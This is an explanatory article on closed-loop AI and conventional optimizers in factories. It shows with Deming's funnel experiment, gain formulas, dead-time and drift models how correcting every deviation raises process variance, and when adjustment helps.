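# Closed-loop AI optimizers in factories and the danger of reacting to noise

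## What does an AI optimizer do in a factory, and what counts as noise?

An AI optimizer is trained software that chooses control actions or targets for an industrial process, such as how far to open a valve, how hot to run a heater, or how much moisture to leave in a product. In closed-loop operation, the plant applies the software's output automatically, while in advisory mode a person must accept it first. The argument for closing the loop is that plant conditions change more often than people have time to adjust for them. However, much of the variation in a plant's measurements is noise, a small scatter around the average that occurs in every process and doesn't reflect a change in the plant. Software that corrects for this scatter can make it larger.

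### The layers of plant control

For example, Petersen (2016), in *Economic Model Predictive Control for Spray Drying Plants*, described a dryer that produces about 7,500 kg of enriched milk powder an hour. Nozzles spray concentrated milk into hot air, the droplets lose most of their water, and beds of moving air then finish drying the powder and cool it. The powder must stay below a maximum moisture content, because wet powder spoils sooner, and it must not become so sticky that it builds up on the chamber walls. Within those limits, the producer gains by leaving the powder as moist as possible, because the water sells at the price of powder and removing it takes energy.

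Sensors, valves, pumps and heaters form the bottom layer of the control system. A low-level controller compares a sensor's reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or pump to close the gap, called the error. The usual type is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Its proportional term responds to the present error, its integral term to the accumulated error, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Many controllers use only the first two terms.

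In Petersen's simulation of a smaller dryer, one such PI controller holds the exhaust air at 80°C by changing the flow of liquid feed, which has a maximum of 140 kg an hour. If the thermometer reads one degree too low, whether because the air cooled or because of measurement noise, the controller cuts the feed by about 7 kg an hour at once, and by a further 1.7 kg an hour for every 30 seconds the error lasts.

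This conventional scheme does not control the powder's moisture. Petersen noted that operators compensate by setting the exhaust temperature high and drying the powder more than necessary. They could keep adjusting the dryer to the weather and the feed, but they have other work and rarely do.

A model predictive controller (MPC) takes over that work. It uses a model of the plant to forecast how several measurements will respond to several adjustments, computes the sequence of adjustments with the best forecast, carries out only the first, and then repeats the process with new measurements. On the industrial dryer, it did this every 20 seconds and forecast an hour ahead. It controlled the exhaust temperature, the exhaust humidity, the powder temperature and the powder's moisture by changing the feed flow and the setpoints of three air heaters. PID loops still held those setpoints. The MPC's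 objective is the sum of two penalties, one for the squared distance of each measurement from its target and one for the squared size of each adjustment. The penalty on adjustments discourages large moves in response to small deviations.

The setpoint optimizer above the MPC, called real-time optimization (RTO), repeatedly refits a plant model to measurements and recalculates the most profitable setpoints. For the dryer, it weighs the value of the powder against the cost of energy, subject to limits on moisture and stickiness. In Petersen's simulations, the RTO layer set new targets every 25 minutes, while the MPC acted every 30 seconds. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the same hierarchy, with a bottom layer that responds within seconds and absorbs the fastest disturbances.

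Reducing variation in the dryer is also worth money to the plant. When moisture varies widely, the plant has to keep the average well below the maximum so that few readings exceed it. With tighter control, it can raise the average. In the industrial experiments, average moisture rose from 2.63% under conventional control to 2.80% under the MPC, and Petersen valued the increase at about €221,000 a year. An optimizer that adds variation has the opposite effect, because the plant then has to lower the average.

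Delays complicate every layer. Campos-Salazar and Gonzalez-Salazar (2026), in *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers*, pointed out that a sheet of pulp takes time to travel through its dryer, so a disturbance at the inlet may not affect moisture at the outlet for several minutes. Control actions also take time to show a visible effect, and this wait is called dead time. A controller that corrects again during the dead time is using measurements that do not yet reflect its previous correction.

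The safety shutdown system has its own sensors and logic, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In a milk-powder dryer, the hazards include fire and dust explosion. Engineers keep the system separate so that a fault in a controller cannot also disable the protection against that fault. The system does not stop an optimizer from overreacting within the safe range, so moisture could swing for months without triggering a shutdown.

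### Where learned software enters

Petersen's team fitted the dryer's model to plant data, but the controller followed a fixed calculation, whereas reinforcement learning improves its own rules by trial. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, using a small reactor whose state is a temperature and a concentration. The software tries an action, such as a high flow of coolant, and records the new state and a cost, which may reflect the distance from a target or the energy used. Many authors use a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Over many trials, the method builds a policy, a mapping from measurements to actions that keeps the total cost low.

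In the survey's example, high coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times in ten, and the other time a disturbance leaves it unchanged. Software that judged the action by that one case alone would wrongly conclude that high coolant flow doesn't lower the temperature.

Learned software can act at several levels of the control hierarchy. It can move a valve or a feed pump directly, as in the batch reactors that Bloor and colleagues review. It can also retune an existing PID controller. In work covered by the survey, McClement and colleagues trained software on a wide range of simulated processes so that it could quickly tune controllers on new ones. Or the software can change the setpoints that the lower layers track.

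Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested that last arrangement with a large language model. The plant was a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Every five minutes the model proposed purity targets for the two products, and an unchanged control layer carried them out. When the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, the language model's accumulated error was at most about 36% of a linear MPC's. When the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was roughly ten times the MPC's. Rosenthal recommends keeping the MPC as the default for steady regulation and using the language model only where the plant needs a new plan. The result comes from one simulated column, but it shows that an optimizer can be good at finding a new operating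 point and still be poor at holding the plant there.

It also matters whether the software is still learning. Engineers can train a policy on a simulator or on old records and then freeze it. They can test the frozen policy before use, and it will keep responding to the same measurements in the same way. Alternatively, the policy can keep learning from the plant it controls. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Petsagkourakis and colleagues on biological processes that combined the two approaches by doing most of the training on an approximate model and then adapting the software to the true process. Adaptation corrects the simulator's errors, but it also lets random events in the plant alter the policy.

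### Common causes, special causes and two mistakes

About a century ago, Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, distinguished variation that deserves a response from variation that does not. He developed the distinction for mass production, where manufacturers had found they could not make two parts exactly alike. *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (Shewhart, 1939) dates the first control chart to 1924.

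Common-cause variation is the steady random variation in a process when nothing about it has changed. A special cause is an identifiable change, such as a stuck valve or a new raw material, that shifts the process. According to the standards organization ASTM (2021), a special cause can appear in the data as a spike, a shift, a trend, or a change in variability. Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* gives the example of a commute that averages 20 minutes but may take 23 in dense traffic and 18 in good weather. Neither figure is a reason to look for a new route.

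Shewhart identified two mistakes that come from confusing the two kinds of variation. The first is reacting to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause. This is called tampering or over-adjustment, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming later demonstrated its effects with his funnel experiment. The second is dismissing a real change as chance. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, illustrated both with a machine operator, who can adjust the machine when it would be better left alone or fail to adjust it when it needs adjustment.

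A dryer controller can make both mistakes. During Petersen's plant experiment, the solids content of the milk feed changed suddenly at 14:35 because the plant had switched from one evaporator to another, and more water began entering the dryer. The MPC reduced production, which kept the moisture within limits. If it had treated the change as random variation, the powder would have come out too wet. Making the same cut after a random dip in the readings would have reduced production unnecessarily.

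Deming attributed common causes of variation to the system itself, including the design of the equipment, the raw materials, and the reliability of the instruments. In his experience, common causes accounted for far more trouble than special causes did, and only management could reduce them. He thought automatic feedback that holds a dimension within bounds was sometimes helpful, but he warned that it can waste material and machine time and said it does not improve the system. For example, an optimizer can compensate for a badly mixed feed without correcting the mixing.

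### The control chart

The variance measures ordinary scatter. It is the average of the squared differences between each reading and the mean of all the readings. Its square root is the standard deviation, written σ (sigma), which has the same units as the readings. When two independent sources of variation act together, their variances add, but their standard deviations do not.

A control chart plots measurements in time order around a center line at the process average, with limits that common-cause variation seldom crosses. These limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the center line. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives a probability of 0.0027 that a point will fall outside them if the readings follow a normal distribution and the process hasn't changed. Three is a convention, and a plant that can tolerate more false alarms can use narrower limits.

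Suppose that the moisture of the milk powder averages 2.80% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. The limits are then 2.65% and 2.95%, so a reading of 2.88% needs no action, but a reading of 2.97% calls for a search for the cause. Suppose also that readings are independent and arrive every 20 seconds, the interval at which Petersen's MPC worked. The average run length is the mean number of samples before the chart signals. Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* gives it as one divided by the probability that a point falls outside the limits. For a process that has not changed, that is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings, which means a false alarm roughly every two hours.

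Now let a special cause raise the average by one standard deviation, to 2.85%. The upper limit is then only two standard deviations away, and the probability of a signal rises to about 0.023 per reading. Detection takes 44 readings on average. Narrower limits would shorten that wait at a price:

| Limits | Mean time between false alarms | Mean time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
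| Two standard deviations | 22 readings (7 minutes) | 6 readings (2 minutes) |
| Three standard deviations | 370 readings (2 hours) | 44 readings (15 minutes) |

Narrowing the control limits reduces one of Shewhart's two mistakes, missing a real change, but increases the other, reacting to chance variation. Widening them has the opposite effect. A controller that responds to every deviation effectively has limits of zero width, so it responds to every real change but also adjusts for chance variation at every step.

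The control limits on such a chart are calculated from the scatter of the process itself, and Deming stressed that they are not specification limits. The dryer's maximum moisture specification is a commercial requirement, and a stable process can still violate it regularly. A process may also have a problem even when every point is inside the control limits. If the first 25 of 30 points lie above the center line and the last five below it, NIST advises looking for a reason, because chance rarely produces such a pattern.

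### White noise, drift and measurement error

The run lengths above depend on each reading being independent of the one before. Random variation of this kind, in which one value does not help predict the next, is called white noise. In many industrial processes, however, a high reading tends to follow another high reading, because tanks mix new material with old, plants recycle solvents, and the weather changes over hours. A disturbance that wanders in this way, so that recent values help predict the next one, is called drift. For the milk dryer, an example is the humidity of the outside air on a summer day.

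In *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (1992), Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. Operators adjusted the amount of catalyst to keep the resin's viscosity near a target of 100 units on a coded scale. The team modeled each measured deviation as the sum of the catalyst's effect, a wandering disturbance, and an independent error in each batch. In their first fit, an average of 86% of the wandering disturbance carried over from one batch to the next, so a disturbance of 10 units would leave an expected 8.6 units in the following batch and 7.4 in the one after that. This happened partly because operators could not fully empty a reactor between batches.

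The independent part had a standard deviation of about 1.22 units. A separate study of the laboratory's measurement error gave 1.2, so nearly all of this part was probably test error rather than variation in the resin. The fitted values imply a standard deviation of about 4.6 units for the wandering part. Because variances add, measurement error made up only about 7% of the total variance when the catalyst was held constant, so most of the movement in that plant's readings came from real changes in the resin.

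The proportions differ from plant to plant, and they matter because correcting a measurement error damages a good product. Suppose a batch of resin is exactly on its target of 100 and the laboratory reports 101.2. An operator or optimizer that corrects for the full 1.2 units will aim the next batch at 98.8. Petersen's MPC guards against this with a state estimator, which compares each reading with the model's forecast and uses the difference to revise its estimate of conditions in the dryer. The estimator gives readings less weight when the sensor is noisier relative to the process, so how well it works depends on how accurately both noise levels have been estimated.

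Drift also complicates the advice to leave common-cause variation alone. Tanks and recycled materials can make a process wander in the same manner for years without any special cause. Part of this common-cause variation is predictable, and an adjustment based on a sound forecast can cancel that part. Vander Wiel and colleagues described automatic control as ineffective or even harmful on a process whose values are independent, and as most effective on one that continually wanders. An optimizer therefore has to separate chance variation from real change, and also separate the predictable part of chance variation from the rest. It can't make the second distinction from a single reading.

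Noise can cause errors in an AI optimizer's next action, its choice of setpoint, and what it learns. The optimizer may respond to a chance deviation or a sensor error with a correction that the process did not need. When it compares two operating points, it may choose the worse one because that point happened to have better results in the hour it was measured. If chance outcomes affect the reward, training can build them into the policy. The effect of an unneeded correction to the dryer's feed may disappear within the hour, but a policy that has been trained on a chance result will repeat the error whenever similar measurements recur.

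## Why does correcting every error make a stable process worse?

People made unneeded corrections in factories long before software did. SPC for Excel's *Over-controlling a Process* (2006) describes a chemical plant that dried PVC resin in a rotary dryer and aimed for a moisture content of 0.2%. The plant tested a sample from the dryer's outlet every two hours. The operator raised the temperature if the moisture was above 0.2% and lowered it if the moisture was below. Bill McNeese, who wrote the account and had worked for the company, concluded that these adjustments increased the variation in the resin.

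Suppose the dryer's moisture averages 0.20% at its usual temperature and one sample reads 0.23% by chance. The operator raises the temperature enough to remove 0.03 percentage points. Because the dryer itself had not changed, this adjustment lowers the average to 0.17%. The next reading combines that offset with a new chance deviation, and the operator responds to both.

McNeese gave no plant measurements, and the details vary between tellings, perhaps because the plant set different targets for different resins. In SPC for Excel's *Control Charts and Adjusting a Process* (2021), the target is 0.10%, and the plant eventually adjusted the dryer only when moisture was outside the range from 0.09% to 0.11%. Such a range helps only if it is wide compared with the dryer's ordinary variation. With a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, about 62% of readings would fall outside it even if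 nobody touched the dryer. A tabletop experiment makes it possible to calculate how much variation such adjustments add, which McNeese's account does not.

### The funnel experiment

Deming used a funnel and a marble to teach managers about over-adjustment. He credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation, as Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, point out. The funnel stands above a sheet of paper with a target on it. Each marble falls through, rolls a little, and comes to rest somewhere near the target, where the experimenter marks the spot. The experimenter makes at least 50 drops under each of four rules:

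1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Measure the marble's error from the target, and move the funnel by the same distance in the opposite direction from its last position.
3. Measure the error in the same way, but move the funnel to the point directly opposite the marble, on the other side of the target.
4. Move the funnel to the spot where the last marble came to rest.

The funnel's position represents the dryer's temperature setting, and the marble's resting place represents the measured moisture. Along a single axis, the marble's resting place is the funnel's position plus a random roll. The rolls are independent, average zero, and have a variance of s².

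Under rule 1, the funnel stays at zero, so the variance of the results is s².

Suppose the funnel under rule 2 is at position a and the marble rolls by e₁, coming to rest at a + e₁. Moving the funnel back by that amount puts it at −e₁, so if the next marble rolls by e₂, it rests at e₂ − e₁. The correction removes the funnel's old offset but replaces it with the reverse of the first roll. Variances of independent quantities add even when one is subtracted from the other, so the variance is 2s². The standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

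Rule 3 sets the funnel as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side. The next marble's error is therefore the previous error reversed, plus new random variation. If the funnel starts over the target, the variance is s² on the first drop, 2s² on the second, and ns² on drop n. The marbles swing from side to side in a pattern that looks like a bow tie. An operator would follow this rule by always calculating the correction from the dryer's standard temperature, forgetting that the last reading already reflected an earlier correction.

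Rule 4 puts the next marble at the last result plus a new roll. The variance again grows to ns², but the marbles drift away instead of alternating. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) compares this to an operator who tries to match the color of each piece to the one before it instead of to the original standard. With a sample every two hours, either rule 3 or rule 4 would raise the standard deviation to about 3.5 times its original value by the twelfth sample, within a day.

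Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, reproduces an example in which Deming applied the same 15 rolls to all four rules. The first marble landed on the target. The next six results were:

| Drop | Rule 1 (the roll itself) | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | −5 | −10 | −14 | 2 |
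| 7 | 2 | 7 | 16 | 4 |

Over the 15 drops, the average squared error was 7.6 under rule 1, 20.7 under rule 2, 84.7 under rule 3 and 17.8 under rule 4. Rule 2's error was more than the expected twice that of rule 1, partly because a roll of 5 came just before a roll of −5. Rule 4 did better than rule 2 only by luck, because the positive and negative rolls happened to cancel and the marble never strayed more than 7 from the target. Over many runs of 15 drops, rule 4's average squared error would be about 8s², roughly four times that of rule 2.

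No other rule could have beaten rule 1, because any adjustment has to rely on past results and the next roll is independent of them. The variance of the result is therefore s² plus the variance of the funnel's position, which is smallest when the funnel doesn't move. Chen and Elsayed, in *Design and Performance Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Mean Estimate*, reach the same conclusion for process controllers, finding that it is best to make no adjustments on white noise. An AI optimizer with more data or a larger model faces the same limit unless it has a measurement that predicts the deviation, such as the moisture of the resin entering the dryer.

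### Correcting part of each error

Most controllers correct only part of an error at each step. The fraction they correct is called the gain, g. A controller with a gain of 0.5 that measures an error of 1 unit moves its setting half a unit in the opposite direction. Rule 2 is the case where g = 1.

To find the effect on variance, follow a single chance deviation of 1 unit and leave out all the later ones. With a gain of 0.5, the first correction puts the next reading at −0.5. The controller then corrects half of that, so the following readings are −0.25, −0.125 and so on. For any gain, the sequence is 1, −g, −g(1 − g), −g(1 − g)², and each term after the second is (1 − g) times the one before. Every chance deviation leaves a trail like this, and the deviations are independent, so the output variance is s² multiplied by the sum of the squares:

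variance = s² × [1 + g²/(1 − (1 − g)²)] = 2s²/(2 − g)

Chen and Elsayed derived a more general formula for a controller that chip factories use between production runs. It reduces to this one when the process average never shifts. At a gain of 0.2, the variance is 1.11s², so the standard deviation rises by only about 5%. At a gain of 1, the variance is 2s², as in the funnel experiment. Above 1, every correction overshoots, and at 1.5 the variance is 4s². The variance grows without limit as the gain approaches 2, where a single deviation of 1 leads to readings that alternate between −2 and 2 indefinitely.

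The actual gain depends on the plant as well as the controller. Suppose a model predicts that one extra degree will remove 0.01 points of moisture, but it removes 0.02. A controller designed to correct 80% of each error will then correct 160% of it, and the variance will be 5s² instead of 1.67s².

The formula describes the readings, but the variance of the product can increase by a larger proportion. If all the scatter comes from the moisture test, the resin doesn't vary while the dryer is left alone. Full correction then doubles the variance of the readings and raises the variance of the resin from zero to s².

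The PID controllers at the bottom of the control system use the same two forms of correction as rules 2 and 3. The integral term works like rule 2, because it adds each correction to the earlier ones. The proportional term works like rule 3, because it calculates each correction from a fixed starting point. Rule 3 becomes stable if the controller corrects only a fraction g of the error, with a variance of s²/(1 − g²). On white noise, that is still more than s² for any g above zero.

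### What dead time adds

The calculation so far assumes that each correction takes full effect by the next reading. With one extra period of dead time, the correction appears one reading later. In the resin dryer, this could happen if the laboratory took more than two hours to report a result.

At a gain of 1, a single chance deviation then produces readings of 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and so on. The first correction arrives after two periods and pushes the process to −1. The process stays there for another period because the controller cannot yet respond to the overshoot, and its response is also too large when it comes. The cycle repeats every six readings, which would be every 12 hours in the resin dryer, so staff could easily attribute it to shift changes. As new deviations keep arriving, the swings grow without limit.

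The variance at lower gains follows from the way the controller updates its setting. Each new setting equals the last setting minus g times the reading before the latest one. That reading was itself the sum of an earlier setting and a chance deviation. Let V be the variance of the setting and C the covariance between consecutive settings, which measures how closely they move together. In a steady state, the update rule gives two equations:

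C = V − gC

V = V + g²V − 2gC + g²s²

The first gives C = V/(1 + g). Substituting this into the second gives V = s² × g(1 + g)/((1 − g)(2 + g)). Adding the variance of the new chance deviation gives the variance of the output:

variance = s² × [1 + g(1 + g)/((1 − g)(2 + g))]

With the extra delay, the variance is 1.6s² at a gain of 0.5, compared with 1.33s² without the delay. At a gain of 0.8, it is 3.57s², compared with 1.67s². The loop becomes unstable at a gain of 1, half the limit without the delay.

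The same problem occurs in continuous control. Control Global's *Dead Time Dominance Does Not Have to Be Deadly* (2012) explains that loops dominated by dead time are more susceptible to noise. In many plants, however, a change in temperature or flow takes effect gradually. Control Global's *Methods to assess whether a change warrants correction via controls* notes that such lags often reduce and mask the added variation. The formulas here apply to a process that responds fully in one step, so they do not exactly predict the behavior of a large tank or a slow dryer.

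### From variance to scrap

Suppose customers accept product within three standard deviations of the target, using the standard deviation of the process before anyone adjusts it. If the process is centered on the target and follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of the product falls outside these limits. When full correction doubles the variance, the same limits are only 3/√2, or 2.12, of the new standard deviations from the target, and the share outside them rises to about 3.4%.

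| Gain | Variance, no extra delay | Out of specification | Variance, one extra period | Out of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00s² | 0.27% | 1.00s² | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.11s² | 0.44% | 1.14s² | 0.49% |
| 0.5 | 1.33s² | 0.94% | 1.60s² | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.67s² | 2.0% | 3.57s² | 11% |
| 1.0 | 2.00s² | 3.4% | no limit | unstable |
| 1.5 | 4.00s² | 13% | no limit | unstable |

Scrap grows faster than variance because few items in a normal distribution lie far from the average. Widening the distribution even modestly therefore multiplies the share of items that fall beyond a distant limit.

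The milk-powder plant could avoid the scrap by lowering its average moisture. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 points and the plant keeps the average three standard deviations below the maximum. Doubling the variance raises the standard deviation to 0.071 points, so the plant has to lower the average by about 0.06 points. If the value of the powder is proportional to its moisture, Petersen's estimate implies a cost of about €80,000 a year.

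### Why a control chart can miss it

McNeese's 2021 article simulates two laboratories that test a color standard with a known value of 100. The test has a standard deviation of 1. One chemist recalibrates the instrument whenever a result differs from 100 by more than 0.1, which is almost every day. The other leaves it alone unless a control chart signals. Neither laboratory's chart signaled a special cause, but over 80 tests the estimated standard deviation was 1.58 in the first laboratory and 1.04 in the second.

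The first chart missed the problem because its limits come from the scatter of the readings, which the recalibrations had already widened. The estimation method widens the limits further. It estimates the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive readings, which are unusually large under full correction because a high reading tends to come before a low one. The true standard deviation under rule 2 is 1.41, but the method would give 1.73 on average, putting the limits nearly 3.7 true standard deviations from the center, where points seldom fall. Georgantzas and Orsini discuss a similar question from quality staff about why the funnel experiment's chart for rule 2 stays close to its center line even though the process has become more variable.

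The tendency to alternate is a better clue. When a controller corrects white noise without extra delay, the correlation between consecutive readings is −g/2, where g is the gain. At full correction it is −0.5, which shows up clearly in 80 readings. At a gain of 0.2 it is −0.1, and a plant would need several hundred readings to distinguish that from zero.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that the process is stable, that its average is already on target, and that it does not drift. An experiment by Shraim shows why the second condition matters. Student volunteers launched a ball from a tabletop catapult, first without adjusting it and then with instructions to hit a target at 80 inches. When they adjusted it, the distance between the control limits rose from 11.1 to 28.1 inches, a factor of 2.5, which is well above what full correction would produce. The students could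 change several settings, including the elevation and the stretch of the rubber band, and some of their corrections probably overshot.

But the unadjusted catapult had averaged about 82 inches, so it needed a correction of about two inches. The students' mistake was to keep adjusting it after individual launches. When they later held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time, the distance between the limits fell to 8.9 inches. Practice may have contributed to that improvement, but the result fits Deming's advice to reduce common-cause variation by changing the system.

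A controller with a constant gain removes an initial offset and then keeps reacting to noise. At a gain of 0.2, about 11% of the offset remains after ten corrections, while a gain of 1 removes it in one step but doubles the variance from then on. Frank Grubbs, whom Deming credited for his work on converging to a target, proposed a gain that shrinks over time. Under his rule, the operator corrects all of the first error, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. After n corrections, the remaining error in the setting is the average of n chance deviations. Its variance is s²/n, so the adjustments shrink toward zero as the process settles on its target.

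Establishing that a process is not drifting or shifting can take a lot of data. When Chen and Elsayed examined the thickness of an oxide layer at a Taiwanese chip factory, they found no significant correlation between readings in a sample of 30 measurements, but they did find one in the full series of 175. They recommend collecting at least 300 to 500 observations before deciding whether a process of this kind needs further control. Many plants would probably find that their processes do drift or shift, judging by MacGregor's objection in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (1990) that the conditions under which control adds variance seldom occur in continuous process industries.

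## When does constant adjustment reduce variation?

MacGregor accepted the arithmetic of the funnel experiment but pointed out that continuous plants had used automatic control with excellent results for decades. In a refinery or chemical plant, conditions in one hour usually carry over into the next. If operators left the settings alone, which works best in the funnel experiment, the product would drift off target.

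Shi (2012), in *Feedforward Control and Process Improvement for Some Time Series Disturbance Models*, quotes Deming's remark that no process is steady except in artificial demonstrations with random numbers. Kacker and Zhang (2008), in *On-Line Process Control*, described the natural state of manufacturing processes as usually nonstationary, which means that a process left alone has no fixed average to return to.

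However, operators in continuous plants can also adjust too much. In *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, a lecture course at MIT, Hardt (2008) described a Harvard Business School professor's study of what Hardt thought was a large mineral-processing plant. The operators were always changing setpoints. With the managers' agreement, the professor disconnected the controls, so the operators kept entering new values that had no effect on the plant, and the variance went down. Hardt told the story from memory and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence, but it is compatible with MacGregor's argument because a process can drift while its operators correct too much of each error.

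### One formula for noise and drift

The standard model of a drifting process is the first-order integrated moving average. A new random shock hits the process before each reading. That reading shows the whole shock, and a fraction L of the shock then stays in the process permanently. If nobody makes any adjustments and the process starts on target, the deviation at reading n is

deviation = eₙ + L(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ₋₁)

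where the e's are independent shocks with variance v. When L is 0, nothing carries over and the readings are white noise. When L is 1, every shock stays in full and the process is a random walk, like the marble when the funnel follows it around the table. Shi puts L between 0.2 and 0.4 for most industrial series.

For example, suppose L is 0.2 in the resin dryer and a shock raises one moisture reading by 0.03 percentage points. By the next reading, 0.006 points of that rise remain. These small remainders accumulate, so the variance of reading n is v[1 + (n − 1)L²]. With a sample every two hours, the variance doubles in about two days, by the 26th reading. By the 100th reading, it is about 5v.

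The funnel calculation needs only one change to cover this process. After a shock of 1 unit, the controller removes g, its gain, while the drift keeps L, so the next reading is L − g instead of −g. Each later reading is again (1 − g) times the one before, and adding the squares gives the variance of the output:

variance = v × [1 + (g − L)²/(g(2 − g))]

Shi derives the same formula, which holds for gains between 0 and 2. When L is 0, it becomes 2v/(2 − g), the result for white noise. When g equals L, the second term is zero and the variance is v, its lowest possible value. The best gain is therefore the fraction of each shock that stays in the process.

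| Gain | L = 0 (white noise) | L = 0.2 | L = 0.4 | L = 1 (random walk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00v | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.05 | 1.03v | 1.23v | 2.26v | 10.3v |
| 0.2 | 1.11v | 1.00v | 1.11v | 2.78v |
| 0.4 | 1.25v | 1.06v | 1.00v | 1.56v |
| 1.0 | 2.00v | 1.64v | 1.36v | 1.00v |

Correcting too little also increases variance. With L at 0.2, full correction adds 64% to the minimum variance, and a gain of 0.05 adds 23% because the process drifts far before the small corrections catch up. Near the best gain, however, the increase is small. An engineer who knows only that L is between 0 and 0.4 can choose a gain of 0.2 and keep the variance within 11% of the minimum.

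A gain below the optimum can be the better choice because it moves the valve or heater less. With L at 0.4, reducing the gain from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the product's variance by 11% but cuts the variance of the adjustments by 72%. This is worthwhile if each movement wears out a valve or upsets another part of the plant. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, concluded that the best scheme depends on such costs, the disturbance, and how the process responds.

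A moderate gain works because it averages out noise. Shi shows that correcting a fixed fraction of each error has the same effect as forecasting the disturbance with an exponentially weighted moving average and canceling the forecast. At a gain of 0.2, the average gives the latest value a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. A single odd reading therefore has little influence, while a lasting change builds up in the average. At a gain of 1, the forecast is the latest value, including all of its noise.

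The formula could also explain what happened at the mineral plant. Suppose its process had an L of 0.2 and its operators corrected every error in full, for a variance of 1.64v. With the controls disconnected, a process that started on target would have a variance below 1.64v for 16 readings, and its average variance would stay below that level for 32. A trial that short would favor leaving the plant alone, although drift would later make the untouched plant worse.

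### Drift that fades

In the integrated model, a process can wander any distance from its target. Many disturbances fade instead, as the one in General Electric's resin reactors did. Suppose a fraction c of the disturbance carries over from one reading to the next, and the measurements contain no error.

Ma, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *EWMA Controller Tuning and Performance Evaluation in a High Mixed System*, derived the output variance for a class of disturbances that includes this one. For this simple case, their result reduces to

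variance with control / variance without control = 2(1 − c)/[(2 − g)(1 − c + gc)]

The ratio is below 1 only if the gain is less than 3 − 1/c. If half of the disturbance carries over, any gain below 1 reduces variance, and full correction (a gain of 1) leaves it unchanged. If a third or less carries over, constant adjustment adds variance at every gain. Successive readings can still be correlated in that case, so a plant can't justify this kind of controller by showing correlation alone.

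The benefit in the middle of the range is modest partly because of how the controller accumulates its corrections. With a carry-over of one half, the best gain reduces the variance by only 11%. A controller that also let its earlier corrections fade at the same rate as the disturbance would reduce it by 25%.

The best gain also depends on the sampling interval. Ma and colleagues studied chip factories in which one machine makes several products and a separate controller adjusts the settings for each product. The controller for a rare product gets readings from only a few of the machine's runs. Suppose 80% of a fading disturbance carries over from one run to the next, and the product is made every tenth run. Only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the disturbance then carries over between the product's readings, so constant adjustment would add variance. If the disturbance is instead a permanent drift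 with an L of 0.2, sampling every tenth run raises the best gain to 0.5, because more shocks accumulate between readings.

If an engineer makes an optimizer sample less often, the right direction to change the gain therefore depends on whether the drift fades. Ma and colleagues expected permanent drift in steps where tools wear quickly, such as polishing, and steadier behavior in photolithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern.

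### The floor that dead time sets

Minimum-variance control is the adjustment rule that gives the smallest output variance achievable with a given disturbance and dead time. The controller forecasts what the disturbance will be when the next correction takes effect and sets the correction to cancel that forecast, leaving only the forecast error. For an integrated moving average disturbance without extra delay, the minimum-variance controller has g = L.

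With dead time, even a perfect forecast model leaves more variation, because a new shock affects several readings before any correction can reach the process. In the integrated model, the shock appears in full in the first reading and at a fraction L in each of the following readings until the correction arrives. With d extra periods of delay, the lowest achievable variance is

floor = v(1 + dL²)

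When L is 0.4, five extra periods raise the floor from v to 1.8v. Harris and Seppala's *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* gives the general version, which replaces L with the size of the shock's effect at each reading during the dead time. With the same actuator and control interval, neither retuning the controller nor switching to a more sophisticated linear one can reduce the variance below this floor. An AI optimizer could get below it by finding a nonlinear pattern in the disturbance or, as with white noise, by using a measurement that gives earlier warning. The plant can also lower the floor by shortening the delay, for example by moving a sensor closer to the dryer's outlet.

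Harris (1989), in *Assessment of control loop performance*, showed that engineers can estimate this floor from data collected during normal operation. No correction for a shock reaches the process until the dead time has passed, so the first part of the shock's effect is the same under any feedback controller. An engineer fits a time-series model to the readings, uses it to work out how a single shock affects successive readings, and adds the squares of the effects that fall within the dead time. The engineer must know the dead time but does not need a plant experiment or a full plant model.

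The Harris index then compares the running loop with the floor. One common version is

index = 1 − (floor/actual variance)

A value of 0 means the loop already achieves the minimum variance, and a value near 1 means most of its variance is avoidable. Harris and Seppala recommend using the mean squared deviation from target instead of the variance, so that a loop holding the wrong average doesn't get a good score.

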